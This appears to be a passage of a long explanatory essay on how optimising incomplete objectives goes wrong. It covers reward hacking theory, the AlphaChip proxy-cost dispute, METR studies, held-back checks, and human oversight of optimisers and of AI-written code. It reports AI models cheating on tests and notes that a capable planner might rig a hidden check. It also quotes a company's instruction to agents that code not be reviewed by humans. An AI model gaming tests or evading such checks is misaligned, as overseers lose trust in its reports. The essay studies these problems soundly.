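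A weak search is unlikely to get that far. An optimiser that tries one random split will spend 50 on speed on average. If it tries nine and keeps the one that spends the most on speed, the average rises to 90, and with 99 tries it rises to 99. More computing power therefore makes the result better by the written objective and worse for the manager.

The possible loss depends on how much harm a shortage of the omitted quantity can do. With square roots, she can lose at most about 4.1 compared with an even split. With logarithms, the total falls by about 4.6 each time b shrinks to a hundredth of its size, and b can keep shrinking, so the loss has no limit. Square roots might suit something people can do without, such as quietness in a machine, while logarithms suit something that ruins everything else when it nearly runs out, such as coolant.

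### The omitted-attributes theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result of this kind. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and a utility function U(s) measures how good she finds a state s. She gives a robot an objective that mentions only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. The model makes four main assumptions:

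- Utility rises whenever any attribute rises.
- The attributes compete for limited resources. A state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute.
- Each attribute has a floor, below which it cannot fall.
- The robot pushes its objective as high as it can go, and nobody changes the objective along the way.

If the world settles into a final state under these assumptions, every attribute left out of the robot's objective ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower one of these attributes a little, use the freed resources to raise one in its objective, and score higher. This may do little harm if the minimums are high.

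The main theorem gives the condition under which optimising an incomplete objective does unlimited harm. The condition is that, for every utility level u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact set. Roughly, this means that continuing to change the world in one direction eventually leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. Under this condition, optimising any incomplete objective will eventually bring utility below any given level, however low, if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The condition is also necessary, since without it some incomplete objective avoids the guaranteed loss.

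Diminishing returns are the usual reason for the condition to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of attribute i as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

which is the utility gained by spending slightly more of the resource on that attribute. The condition holds if every sensitivity shrinks towards zero as its attribute grows, provided that utility and cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute and that no attribute ever becomes almost free. In the manager's case, the square roots limit the loss because b stops at zero, where it has done only modest damage.

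Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that ranks posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best total is 20, with 5 for each. If the designers can measure only revenue and engagement quality, maximising those two gives about 7.1 for each and nothing for the others, a total of 14.1. During optimisation, the total rises at first because the site starts with diversity and well-being to spare, so early results would encourage the designers to continue.

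### Two remedies

One remedy is for the robot to leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain on a suitable objective is then a real gain. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that it is difficult to build a robot that avoids affecting things nobody has listed. The remedy can also prevent any progress. If a manager has already allocated her whole budget, she can't raise attribute a without cutting attribute b, so a robot that must leave b unchanged can't help her.

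The other remedy is for the person to revise the objective at regular intervals, or switch the robot off. This gives no guarantee if the robot would wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, because it could do great damage even in a short run. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for the attributes in its objective. Under this assumption, small improvements in the objective always raise utility if the objective includes whichever attributes are most sensitive at the moment. The manager would have the robot increase a only until it reaches 50. The robot must also work slowly enough for her to react in time.

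Combining the remedies gives the best result. At each step, the person names only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot trades one against the other while leaving the rest unchanged. If utility has diminishing returns and costs don't fall as attributes grow, this process converges on the best possible state. The person never has to list everything she cares about, but she must judge correctly at every step what matters most and least.

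### When a partial objective is safe

Engineers routinely use incomplete objectives without disaster, mainly because their problems violate the theorem's assumptions. Many omitted attributes don't compete with the objective. A bracket's colour has no effect on its mass, and a shorter pipe is often cheaper and loses less pressure. Returns also may not diminish. If the manager valued the two kinds of spending equally and at a constant rate, every split would be worth the same and ignoring b would lose her nothing.

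The worst result of most engineering omissions is also tolerable, such as one wasted print, and the search is usually as narrow as the bracket solver's. The website in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is riskier in all these respects. Its software acts directly on people for years, and the designers may not notice the damage until long after it begins.

A constraint can protect an omitted quantity even if nobody knows its exact value. If the manager requires b to be at least 40, maximising a gives a true value of 14.07, compared with the best possible 14.14. Even a limit of 20 gives 13.4. Crude limits are therefore an easy way to make a partial objective much safer, but the manager can only set them for quantities she has thought of.

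### Proxies that cannot be gamed

It would be better to have a proxy that is safe however hard an optimiser pushes. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when such a proxy exists. They call a proxy reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that it ranks in the opposite order to the true reward:

J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′), but J_true(π) < J_true(π′)

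A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J is its expected total reward. If no two policies exist where one has a higher J under the proxy reward but a lower J under the true reward, improving the proxy can never make the true result worse.

They give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, never reverses the true order. Ignoring small differences can also be safe. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the robot can treat them as equal without preferring a worse result. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, it can't, because it would choose the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5, over the kitchen alone.

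This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. With the proxy that ignores the kitchen, cleaning only the attic, with certainty, scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the kitchen with certainty and the attic with a probability of 0.9 scores 0.9 on the proxy but 1.9 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot may choose among all policies, including random ones, some change in behaviour will raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward, unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them scores every policy the same. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the robot takes each action in each situation. If two such sums use genuinely different weights, some small change in behaviour will raise one and lower the other. The result still holds if the robot considers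 only policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only policies that are almost free of randomness.

With a finite list of policies, there is a useful proxy that can't be hacked and isn't just a copy of the true ranking, provided the policies' patterns of behaviour don't all lie on a single line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this condition as a small correction. The result shows only that such a proxy exists, and a designer who doesn't know the true reward has no obvious way to recognise it.

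The same paper extends the argument from rewards to simulations. An optimiser usually tests candidates in a model of the world. If the model is wrong, the optimiser may rank a policy above one that does better in reality, even with a perfect reward. The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large, and that restricting the search to a finite list doesn't always prevent them. Planning only a limited distance ahead can avoid large reversals if small ones are acceptable. The bracket could have the same problem because its solver works only with simulated stress.

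Calling a proxy "hackable" is a much weaker criticism than it sounds, because the proxy only has to reverse the true ranking of one pair of policies, however small the difference and however unlikely the optimiser is to find it. The definition also covers cases where the proxy undervalues excellent behaviour. Skalse and colleagues remark that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident, so it hardly matters if a dishwashing reward gives no credit for doing so. Their theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every policy, but it doesn't show how often optimisation goes wrong.

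### Stopping early

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimising a proxy goes wrong in small simulated environments, such as grids, cliffs and branching trees. They paired random true rewards with proxies that differed from them by varying amounts, and optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. Falls were less common when the proxy was closer to the true reward. The exact figure is a poor guide to real projects, since nobody designs rewards at random, but it suggests that the effect is neither rare nor universal.

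Their explanation is geometric. Suppose a manager has a budget of 100 and has spent 10 each on a and b. The true value is a + 2b, but the proxy is a alone. Raising a increases the true value until the budget runs out at a = 90, where the true value is 110. After that, a can grow only if b shrinks, and the true value falls to 100 by the time b reaches 0. The proxy is the same throughout, but the budget limit forces the search in a direction where raising the proxy lowers the true value. The example has no diminishing returns, so the true value can fall without them.

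Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule. They represent each reward as an arrow and measure the difference between two rewards by the angle between their arrows. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, the optimiser should stop when

gain in proxy ÷ change in behaviour < sin θ × size of the proxy reward

The angle between a and a + 2b is about 63 degrees, so sin θ is 0.89. Before the budget runs out, the manager gains 1 on the proxy for each unit of change. Afterwards she has to change both a and b, and gains only 0.71 per unit. This is below 0.89, so under the rule she correctly stops at a = 90. If she had believed the angle was at most 30 degrees, the threshold would have been 0.5, and she would have carried on and lost 10.

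Given a correct bound, the rule prevented a fall in every experiment. But it stops as soon as any reward within the permitted angle might begin to fall, and this caution lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule also can't correct a bad objective. The manager stops at 110, though spending everything on b would have given her 200.

θ is hard to find in practice, since a designer who knew exactly how her proxy differed from what she wanted could correct it. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the bound from a costly but reliable source, such as expert judgement. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point where optimisation becomes harmful, and concludes that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI. The premise is plausible for a system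 with a very broad purpose. The conclusion also depends on the paper's claim that the resulting loss of control would be irreversible, which would make it a bad policy to wait for signs of trouble. An engineer optimising brackets, by contrast, can go too far, look at the result and go back.

### Chip placement

Chip design offers a rare chance to compare a heavily optimised proxy with the final result. Early in the process, designers place macros, large blocks such as memory. Later they place the much smaller standard cells and route the wires. *DiversePlace* (2026) points out that a placement's quality is known only after these later stages, so a system that learns to place macros has to train on a proxy. Researchers at Google described such a system in *Nature* in 2021, and later named it AlphaChip. It places macros one by one, and its reward is the negative of a proxy cost.

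Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, tested AlphaChip against older methods. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, used this version of the cost:

proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

They then ran the placements through a commercial design tool and measured the finished layouts. One measure was total negative slack, the sum of how late signals arrive across the chip. The table gives their results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor, in 45-nanometre technology. Lower is better in both columns.

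| Origin of the placement | Proxy cost | Total lateness of signals (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 3,013 |
| AlphaChip, with Google's pre-training | 0.970 | 1,487 |
| Commercial tool | 1.024 | 356 |
| AlphaChip, trained from scratch | 1.057 | 1,203 |
| RePlAce, an academic tool | 1.151 | 868 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 322 |

Ranking the methods by timing on BlackParrot almost exactly reverses their ranking by proxy cost. Simulated annealing, which tries random changes and applies a steadily stricter test for keeping them, has the best proxy cost and the worst timing, while the human expert has the reverse. The pattern is less clear on another design, MemPool Group, but AlphaChip with pre-training has the best proxy cost there and the second-worst timing of six, the same timing rank it has on BlackParrot.

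Across all nine test cases, annealing had a better proxy cost than AlphaChip in six and shorter final wiring in seven, but AlphaChip had better timing in six. The proxy cost includes wirelength but not timing, so this is roughly what one would expect from the omitted-attributes theorem. Nine cases are too few to be sure of the pattern, and the methods differ in other ways.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) give Google's very different account in *That Chip Has Sailed*. They say that AlphaChip produces superhuman layouts, that Alphabet uses it in its most advanced chips, and that outside chipmakers have extended it. They object that an earlier paper by Kahng's group left out pre-training, used a twentieth of the experience collectors and half the GPUs, stopped training too soon, and relied on test cases unlike modern chips.

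Cheng and colleagues revised their assessment to answer these objections. They started from the pre-trained system that Google released in 2024, raised the number of collection processes from 26 to 256, doubled the recommended training time and added designs in 7-nanometre technology. On the only public Google design, their runs reached a better proxy cost than Google's own published run. Poor training is therefore unlikely to explain the results, though Google used 512 collection processes in the original work, and neither its data nor its code is fully available.

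Most of this dispute is about how well AlphaChip optimises, and settling that wouldn't fix the proxy. Even if Google is right that more training lowers the proxy cost, the BlackParrot results give little reason to expect better timing. Google's use of AlphaChip in real chips is good evidence that a placement found this way can be good enough, but not that the one with the lowest proxy cost is the best. *DiversePlace* suggests that a system should return several good and varied placements, so that one can be chosen at a later design stage. That seems sensible, because the later stages measure things the proxy leaves out.

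### Tests and maintainers

Automatic tests are the usual proxy for good software. In August 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared them with a fuller review in *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. About 38% of its attempts passed the tests, but METR found that none of these could be added to the project without changes. They would have needed another 20 to 30 minutes of work on average, because they lacked tests of their own or documentation, or were badly written.

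METR's follow-up of March 2026, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 changes written by AI systems. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, so the test scores overstated how much of the code was usable. This estimate allows for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, which was considerable. They accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had merged. Unlike human contributors, the AI systems had no chance to respond to comments.

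Neither study shows that optimisation caused the gap. A novice programmer can also write ugly code that passes every test. The tests in these studies accepted work that the maintainers didn't want, whereas earlier audits of SWE-bench found tests that rejected good work.

Cheating gives more direct evidence of what a strong search does to a test. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. The estimates range from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scores attempts in which the model cheated. A cheat counts as a success if the written test is the whole specification, so counting it as a failure requires a standard that the test doesn't contain. METR doesn't consider the figures robust, but they differ by a factor of more than twenty, so this scoring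 decision matters more than almost anything else in the measurement.

### Holding requirements back

An engineer wants to know whether an optimiser is exploiting her objective before she relies on the result. Jeremy Gillen's essay *Detect Goodhart and shut down* borrows a method from machine learning, where developers test a model on data they kept out of its training. A model that does well on the training data but badly on the rest has probably learned patterns specific to the training data. Gillen proposes that the engineer similarly describe what she wants in several overlapping ways, give the optimiser only some of the descriptions, and check its plan against the others.

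For example, somebody might ask an AI system for hot coffee on her desk within five minutes. She would hold back requirements such as these:

- The building's use of energy and water stays within normal bounds.
- Nothing in the house makes a loud noise.
- The number of people in the house stays the same.
- The plan uses the kettle in the kitchen.

A sensible plan would pass even if it were made without the list. If a plan fails, the objective is probably at fault, and the designer should rework it before anyone carries out the plan.

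A requirement held back from the solver is useful mostly for what it suggests about requirements nobody has written. An engineer designing a bracket could give her solver limits on mass, stress and deflection, and hold back the requirement that a tool can reach the bolts. If the lightest bracket blocks the bolts, she learns that her objective allows impractical shapes and has reason to look for other faults. The drawback is that the solver wastes computation on designs she could have ruled out. She also can't keep revising the objective until a design passes, because the held-back requirement would then have shaped the design and would no longer be an independent check.

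Steven Byrnes objected that the method may also block the clever, unexpected solutions that people want AI systems to find. In his view, a check that reliably stops gaming will also stop clever solutions, because "clever" and "gaming" describe the same kind of plan and people choose the word according to whether they like the result.

Gillen replied that gaming exploits a gap between the written objective and what the designer wants, whereas a clever solution doesn't. If the designer holds back as checks only things she wants, there is no reason for a clever plan to fail them. Byrnes accepted this for requirements that seem redundant and that people want for their own sake, and called it good conservative design. His objection still applies to requirements that only describe how somebody expects a solution to look. In the coffee example, the designer probably wants quiet but may not care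 about the kettle, so a plan that used a better coffee machine would fail the kettle check for no good reason.

This answers much of the objection, but the designer must still separate what she wants from what she merely expects. That can be hard to do in advance, especially if she only discovers what she wants by looking at the result.

A more serious weakness is that a planner may look for a plan that passes the check while still exploiting the objective, if it has information that a check will take place. A numerical solver for brackets can't do this, because it has no information about anything outside its equations. A capable AI system might do so, even without being told the exact held-back requirements.

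Gillen proposes giving the system a conditional goal, which is to pursue the task if the objective is correctly specified and otherwise to shut down. To check the objective, the system would work out the plan it would make if it expected to act immediately, with no check, and then test that plan against the held-back requirements. Gillen also suggests making shutdown the more attractive outcome, so that a system that rigs the test will rig it towards shutting down. The scheme depends on keeping all knowledge of the check out of the trial planning, and on building the condition into the system's goals so that it aims for an accurate result. Gillen thinks the first is feasible and admits that the second could be very difficult. Nobody can yet write such a goal into a trained AI system with any confidence, so for now the method is best suited to optimisers that have no information about being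 tested.

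## Keeping people's judgement in the optimisation process

Somebody still has to write held-back requirements in advance. An engineer who can recognise a good bracket more easily than she can describe one may do better to make part of the decision herself, during the search or after it. This takes her attention, which is much scarcer than computing time, so a good procedure requires only judgements that she can make fairly quickly and the optimiser can't make at all.

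### Choosing after the search

The simplest procedure is to have the solver find many Pareto-optimal designs and let the engineer pick one. She doesn't have to decide in advance how much extra stiffness would justify an extra gram, because she can see how much stiffness each gram would add. With two aims, she can plot the designs as a curve and look for a bend, beyond which a small gain on one aim means a large loss on the other. She will also notice if a rib runs across the bolts.

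The number of designs she has to look at grows quickly with the number of aims. If 1,000 designs have random, unrelated scores, on average about 7 of them are Pareto-optimal on two aims, 29 on three and 157 on five. At two minutes each, 157 designs would take her more than five hours. The number is usually higher if the aims conflict and lower if designs that score well on one aim tend to score well on the others. Choosing afterwards therefore works best with two or three aims and designs that somebody can judge at a glance.

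A less obvious weakness is that the solver returns only the designs that do best on the written aims. Suppose one bracket has reachable bolts but weighs five grams more than another and is no stiffer. It isn't Pareto-optimal on mass and stiffness, so the engineer never sees it. She can set the solver to return nearly optimal designs as well, but then she has more designs to review.

### Changing the problem between runs

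She could also look at one result, add a constraint that rules out whatever is wrong with it, and run the solver again. She then writes only the constraints that turn out to matter. This suits problems where she can say what is wrong with a result but couldn't have predicted it. According to *Optimization meets participation*, people often struggle to state their preferences about school zones before they see feasible ones. Its method therefore alternates between generating zones and letting people revise what they asked for.

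In each round, the designer has to review the result and then wait for the next one. If a run takes 30 minutes, she can fit at most 16 into an eight-hour day, and she will probably turn to other work in between. If it takes 30 seconds, she can try a constraint just to see how much worse it makes the result. The main risk is that she stops at the first result without an obvious fault, when a different starting point might have led her to a better one.

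### Learning from comparisons

Sometimes a person can tell which of two designs she prefers but can't say why. Preferential Bayesian optimisation needs only her choices. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2017) aims to find the best design with as few comparisons as possible, and cites evidence that people judge differences better than absolute amounts.

The method assumes that a hidden function f scores how much she likes each design. *Efficient Exploration in Binary and Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2021) gives a standard formula for the probability that she picks x over x′:

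P(x preferred to x′) = Φ(f(x) − f(x′))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two designs with equal scores each win half the time, and a design whose score is higher by 1 wins 84% of the time. Because f is unknown, the software starts with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which similar designs usually have similar scores.

Suppose she wants the most comfortable handle for a tool and can make it 20, 30, 40 or 50 millimetres thick. At first each score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of handles 10 millimetres apart have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with every further 10 millimetres. One round then goes as follows:

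1. The software proposes the 20 and 40 millimetre handles, and gives each an even chance of winning.
2. She holds both and picks the thicker one.
3. The software updates its estimates of all four scores using Bayes' rule.
4. A rule called an acquisition function chooses the next pair.

| Thickness | Expected score before | Expected score after |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mm | 0 | −0.38 |
| 30 mm | 0 | 0 |
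| 40 mm | 0 | 0.38 |
| 50 mm | 0 | 0.19 |

She has never held the 50 millimetre handle, but its estimate has risen because its thickness is closer to the winner's than to the loser's. Repeating the first comparison would give the software fairly little information, since the 40 millimetre handle would win again about 70% of the time. A sensible acquisition function would pair 40 with 50, where the odds are about 55 to 45 and the untried handle has a good chance of being the best.

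A comparison takes little effort but reveals at most one bit of information. The method suits comfort, taste and other qualities that somebody can compare in seconds. It would be a poor way to choose a whole city's bus schedule, because comparing two schedules properly might take days and the answer wouldn't record the reason. *DT-PBO* (2025) partly addresses this problem by replacing the Gaussian process with a decision tree, which a person can read. But the engineer still needs fairly stable preferences, or the software will be estimating an f that changes as she answers. Developers of language models use the same kind of comparison to train reward models, on a far larger scale.

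### Boston's school start times

School districts have tried using optimisation to set school start times, and people cared a great deal about the result. One bus can serve two schools if they start far enough apart, so a district can save money by spreading start times across the morning. The best time for one school therefore depends on the times of the others, and the software can't choose each one separately. With 133 schools and three possible times, there are 3¹³³ schedules, or about 10⁶³.

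Boston Public Schools began with its bus routes, launching a competition in the winter of 2016 for a better way to plan them. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won with an algorithm that assigned children to stops, joined the stops into routes and assigned buses to the routes. According to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, this cut the fleet by 7%, or about 50 buses, in the summer of 2017 and saved roughly $5 million a year.

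The same researchers then worked on school start times. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) describes a model that estimates how a schedule would affect transport costs and weighs this against other aims, including later starts for teenagers, because there is medical evidence that early starts harm them. In December 2017 the Boston School Committee unanimously approved a new schedule.

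The schedule would have moved many younger children to a 7.15 start and ended their school day in the early afternoon, hours before most parents finish work. Parents, community groups and city councillors complained, and the district shelved the plan two weeks after the vote, according to the University of Virginia's Darden business school. "When your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture," Dimitris Bertsimas later told K-12 Dive, an education news site. The district kept working with the team on bus routes.

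Bertsimas is right that a schedule can be better overall and still harm particular families, but those families had good reason to object. A parent who has arranged her job around an 8.30 start is harmed when it moves, and she knows much more about that harm than any model of the district captures. By the time families saw the times for their own schools, they could only accept the whole schedule or fight it. Better optimisation of the same objective probably wouldn't have saved the plan.

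### San Francisco's second attempt

In December 2020 San Francisco's school district asked Arthur Delarue, one of the Boston researchers, for help. A new California law required high schools to start no earlier than 8.30 and middle schools no earlier than 8.00, and the district's schools had as many as 18 different start times between them. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* (Delarue, Lian and Martin, 2026) describes a method that let officials explore schedules without going through the researchers each time.

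The researchers first replaced Boston's detailed estimate of transport costs with a much simpler one, which made the result less exact but cut each run from 30 minutes to tens of seconds. They narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand good schedules, then gave officials a spreadsheet where they could tick constraints and see the best schedules that met them. Delarue says they wanted schedules that were "good enough" and would not far exceed the bus budget. In INFORMS's press release *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), Zhen Lian says, "we gave them the tools to explore what was possible."

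In April 2021 the district had its new schedule, with start times of 7.50, 8.40 and 9.30. The schedule also aligned the end of the day at many nearby elementary schools, so that their teachers could train together. Optimising only for buses and sleep would have given this alignment no weight.

| | Boston | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| What the software calculated | Detailed bus routes, and start times that balanced transport costs with other aims | Start times, with a simpler estimate of transport costs |
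| Time for one run on start times | 30 minutes | Tens of seconds |
| New start times | Approved, then shelved after two weeks | Adopted at all 133 schools |
| Annual savings | About $5 million, all from bus routes | Nearly $5.5 million |
| Public reaction | Complaints from parents, community groups and councillors | Majority approval in a survey a year later |

Delarue and colleagues explain the difference with a model of two teams that depend on each other, because only the officials know the aims and only the researchers can solve the problem. In the model, making the teams less dependent on each other helps more than making either of them faster. If the officials meet the researchers once a week and need 20 revisions, the work takes 20 weeks whether a run lasts 30 minutes or 30 seconds. With a spreadsheet and fast runs, they could finish in an afternoon.

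The comparison doesn't prove that the spreadsheet weakened opposition in San Francisco. The law required San Francisco to change its start times, whereas Boston chose to. San Francisco's pupils were also learning from home when it set the new times, so families already expected new routines in the autumn. Either of these differences could have weakened opposition even if San Francisco had used Boston's method. There is better evidence that the tool helped officials find out what they wanted, since the schedule includes aims that came from the schools.

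The survey shows mild approval. INFORMS reports that the survey covered nearly 28,000 elementary school families and staff, and that a majority approved. *Surprise?* (2023), a Georgia Tech project, counts 6,304 responses from families, who gave the new times an average of 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral. The average was 3.41 among Asian families, 3.24 among white families and 2.98 among African American families. The INFORMS count may be higher because it includes everybody who received the survey.

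In both cities, officials rather than residents decided which trade-offs to make. Involving residents more directly may help, partly because people sometimes assume that goals conflict when they don't. *A community-driven optimization framework for redrawing school attendance boundaries* (2025) finds plans that reduce income segregation and make transport more efficient while keeping the paths from elementary to high school stable. But it reports that policymakers still find it hard to build the political will for change.

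### Designers and their tools

People don't always use their judgement when a procedure leaves room for it. Bunt, Berdanier and Brown (2024), in *Optimization in Parametric Design Thinking*, watched ten graduate students and nine practitioners design an atrium for an imaginary client. The participants had to consider its appearance and two of three other criteria: solar radiation, daylight and structural stiffness. Some studied the best options, edited their model and ran the optimisation tool again. A few then altered the best design slightly to meet a goal they had not encoded. Others took the first option the tool offered without reviewing the rest. Two participants didn't use an optimiser, one of them to have more control over the design.

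The most useful judgement sometimes came before the search had finished. One participant noticed that the structure flattened and disappeared as the tool moved two variables towards certain values, and repeatedly ran the tool and corrected the model before allowing a full search. A list of final scores might well have hidden this fault, but it was obvious to anyone watching the shapes on screen. The study is too small to show how common each habit is, and people may take more care over a real building than in a single session.

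Ideally, the tool would handle what it can measure and leave the designer free to think about the rest. Saadi, Chong and Yang (2024), in *The effect of targeting both quantitative and qualitative objectives in generative design*, found that participants felt able to leave the quantitative goal to the tool and concentrate on the qualitative ones. This is useful only if the tool does its part well. In a related experiment, 34 people did design tasks with and without generative tools. The designs they made without the tools scored higher on the measured goal, while those made with the tools varied more in appearance.

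### When overriding lowers results

Giving a person the final decision can make results worse, which is consistent with the studies in which formulas matched or beat expert predictions. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied a car parts retailer whose merchants could override software that recommended which products to drop. The overrides reduced profit by nearly 6% on average, though they raised it for products whose sales were still growing. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who set bail with the help of an algorithm. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than if they had chosen cases to override at random.

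Other experiments have had the opposite result. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises a later one by Kesavan and colleagues, also at a car parts chain, in which people could adjust the forecasts used by an inventory algorithm. This raised profit by 4.92% on average, and helped most with high-margin products, products with little sales history and those from large suppliers. The people in this experiment changed the algorithm's inputs, whereas the merchants replaced its recommendations. This may explain the difference, since somebody may know that a nearby garage is about to close but is unlikely to calculate stock levels better than software does. However, the two experiments involved different decisions, so other explanations are possible.

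The same introduction describes research by Balakrishnan and colleagues into why overrides fail. They found that people tend to take a fixed average of their own forecast and the algorithm's, whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks. Suppose the algorithm forecasts sales of 100 and the shopkeeper expects 140, so she orders 120. She should have ordered nearly 140 if she knew about a festival that wasn't in the data, but about 100 if she only had a hunch. Telling people which facts the algorithm uses reduced the problem, because they could then see whether their own information was new.

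Removing people completely is also risky. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, mention a textbook that pricing software offered for $23 million. Two sellers' programs each based their price on the other's, one setting it slightly lower and the other about 27% higher, so both prices kept climbing. In another case, software priced thousands of products at a penny and cost some small sellers up to £100,000. Anybody who had looked at these prices would have stopped them. So people are probably most useful when they have information that the algorithm lacks, or when an error is so obvious that spotting it takes no skill.

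The studies of overrides all had an agreed measure of success, such as profit, so they are a poor guide to cases where an engineer rejects a bracket because she wants a different balance of mass and stiffness.

### More output than people can review

A person can also keep the right to reject results but lack the time to use it. Software companies now have good data on this, because programmers usually submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague can review before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer with AI. By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 a month.

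The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, leaving about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Reviewers commented on about as many pull requests per month as before, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Automated reviewers covered 84% of pull requests by the end, up from about 19%.

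The percentages understate the change because the total grew so much. For every 100 pull requests at the start there were about 310 at the end, so the number that no person had reviewed rose from roughly 11 to 99.

Quality did not visibly collapse. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of fixes. He and colleagues warn that these measures are coarse and miss problems such as code that is hard to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI. But its target counted only merged pull requests, so the company could meet it without anyone noticing how much less its staff were reading.

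Open-source projects show a similar pattern among the heaviest users of automation, or "fleet operators". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related code from 224 organisations. Somebody other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use. For fleet operators, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Overall, the gap between AI-written and other changes was much smaller, with a median of 8.1 percentage points, and it disappeared after adjusting for who contributed them. How a contributor works may therefore matter more than whether AI wrote a particular change.

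Some companies have deliberately given up human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the company StrongDM gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." It also reports that developers use AI to help them understand changes and decide which need attention. This could save a reviewer a lot of time, but she would then depend on the AI to flag the changes she would have objected to.

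He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes can go through without human review. A company could also have reviewers read a random sample closely instead of skimming everything. If 5% of changes share a fault that a careful reader would notice, carefully reviewing 45 randomly chosen changes gives a 90% chance of finding at least one example. That is enough to discover that the specification or the tests need work, but most of the faulty changes will already have gone through, so someone still needs to read every change that would be hard or impossible to undo.

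## Using learned models to fill in what was left unsaid

Nobody can read everything an optimiser produces, so an engineer might have a learned model predict what she would think of each result. The model learns her judgement from a reward she wrote for other situations, choices she made between pairs of results, or a page of principles, and applies it to cases these don't cover. Developers of language models depend on this approach because nobody has a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question.

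### Treating a written reward as evidence

A designer usually writes a reward with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) gives the example of Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She expects only grass and dirt, so she never thinks about lava. If the robot takes her reward literally, it may drive through lava because that is the shortest way.

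With inverse reward design, the robot treats the written reward as a clue to the true one. It calculates how probable each possible true reward is, given that Alice wrote this one for a world of grass and dirt:

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) ÷ Z(w)

Here w̃ is the list of weights Alice wrote, w is a candidate for the weights she would really want, and M is the environment she had in mind. P(w) is the probability of w before anyone sees her reward. φ̃ records how much of each terrain the robot would cross in M if it followed w̃, so w·φ̃ is the value of that behaviour if w is the true reward. A larger β means Alice is better at designing rewards. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward she could have written, which stops the formula from favouring a w that gives all behaviour a high value.

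M contains no lava, so changing lava's weight in w changes neither w·φ̃ nor Z(w). Alice's reward therefore gives the robot no information about lava. In an invented example, every square subtracts 1 point, and each lava square is equally likely to add −10, 0 or 10. The robot can take a short route of four squares, two of them lava, or a detour of ten dirt squares.

| Extra points per lava square | Short route | Detour |
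|---|---|---|
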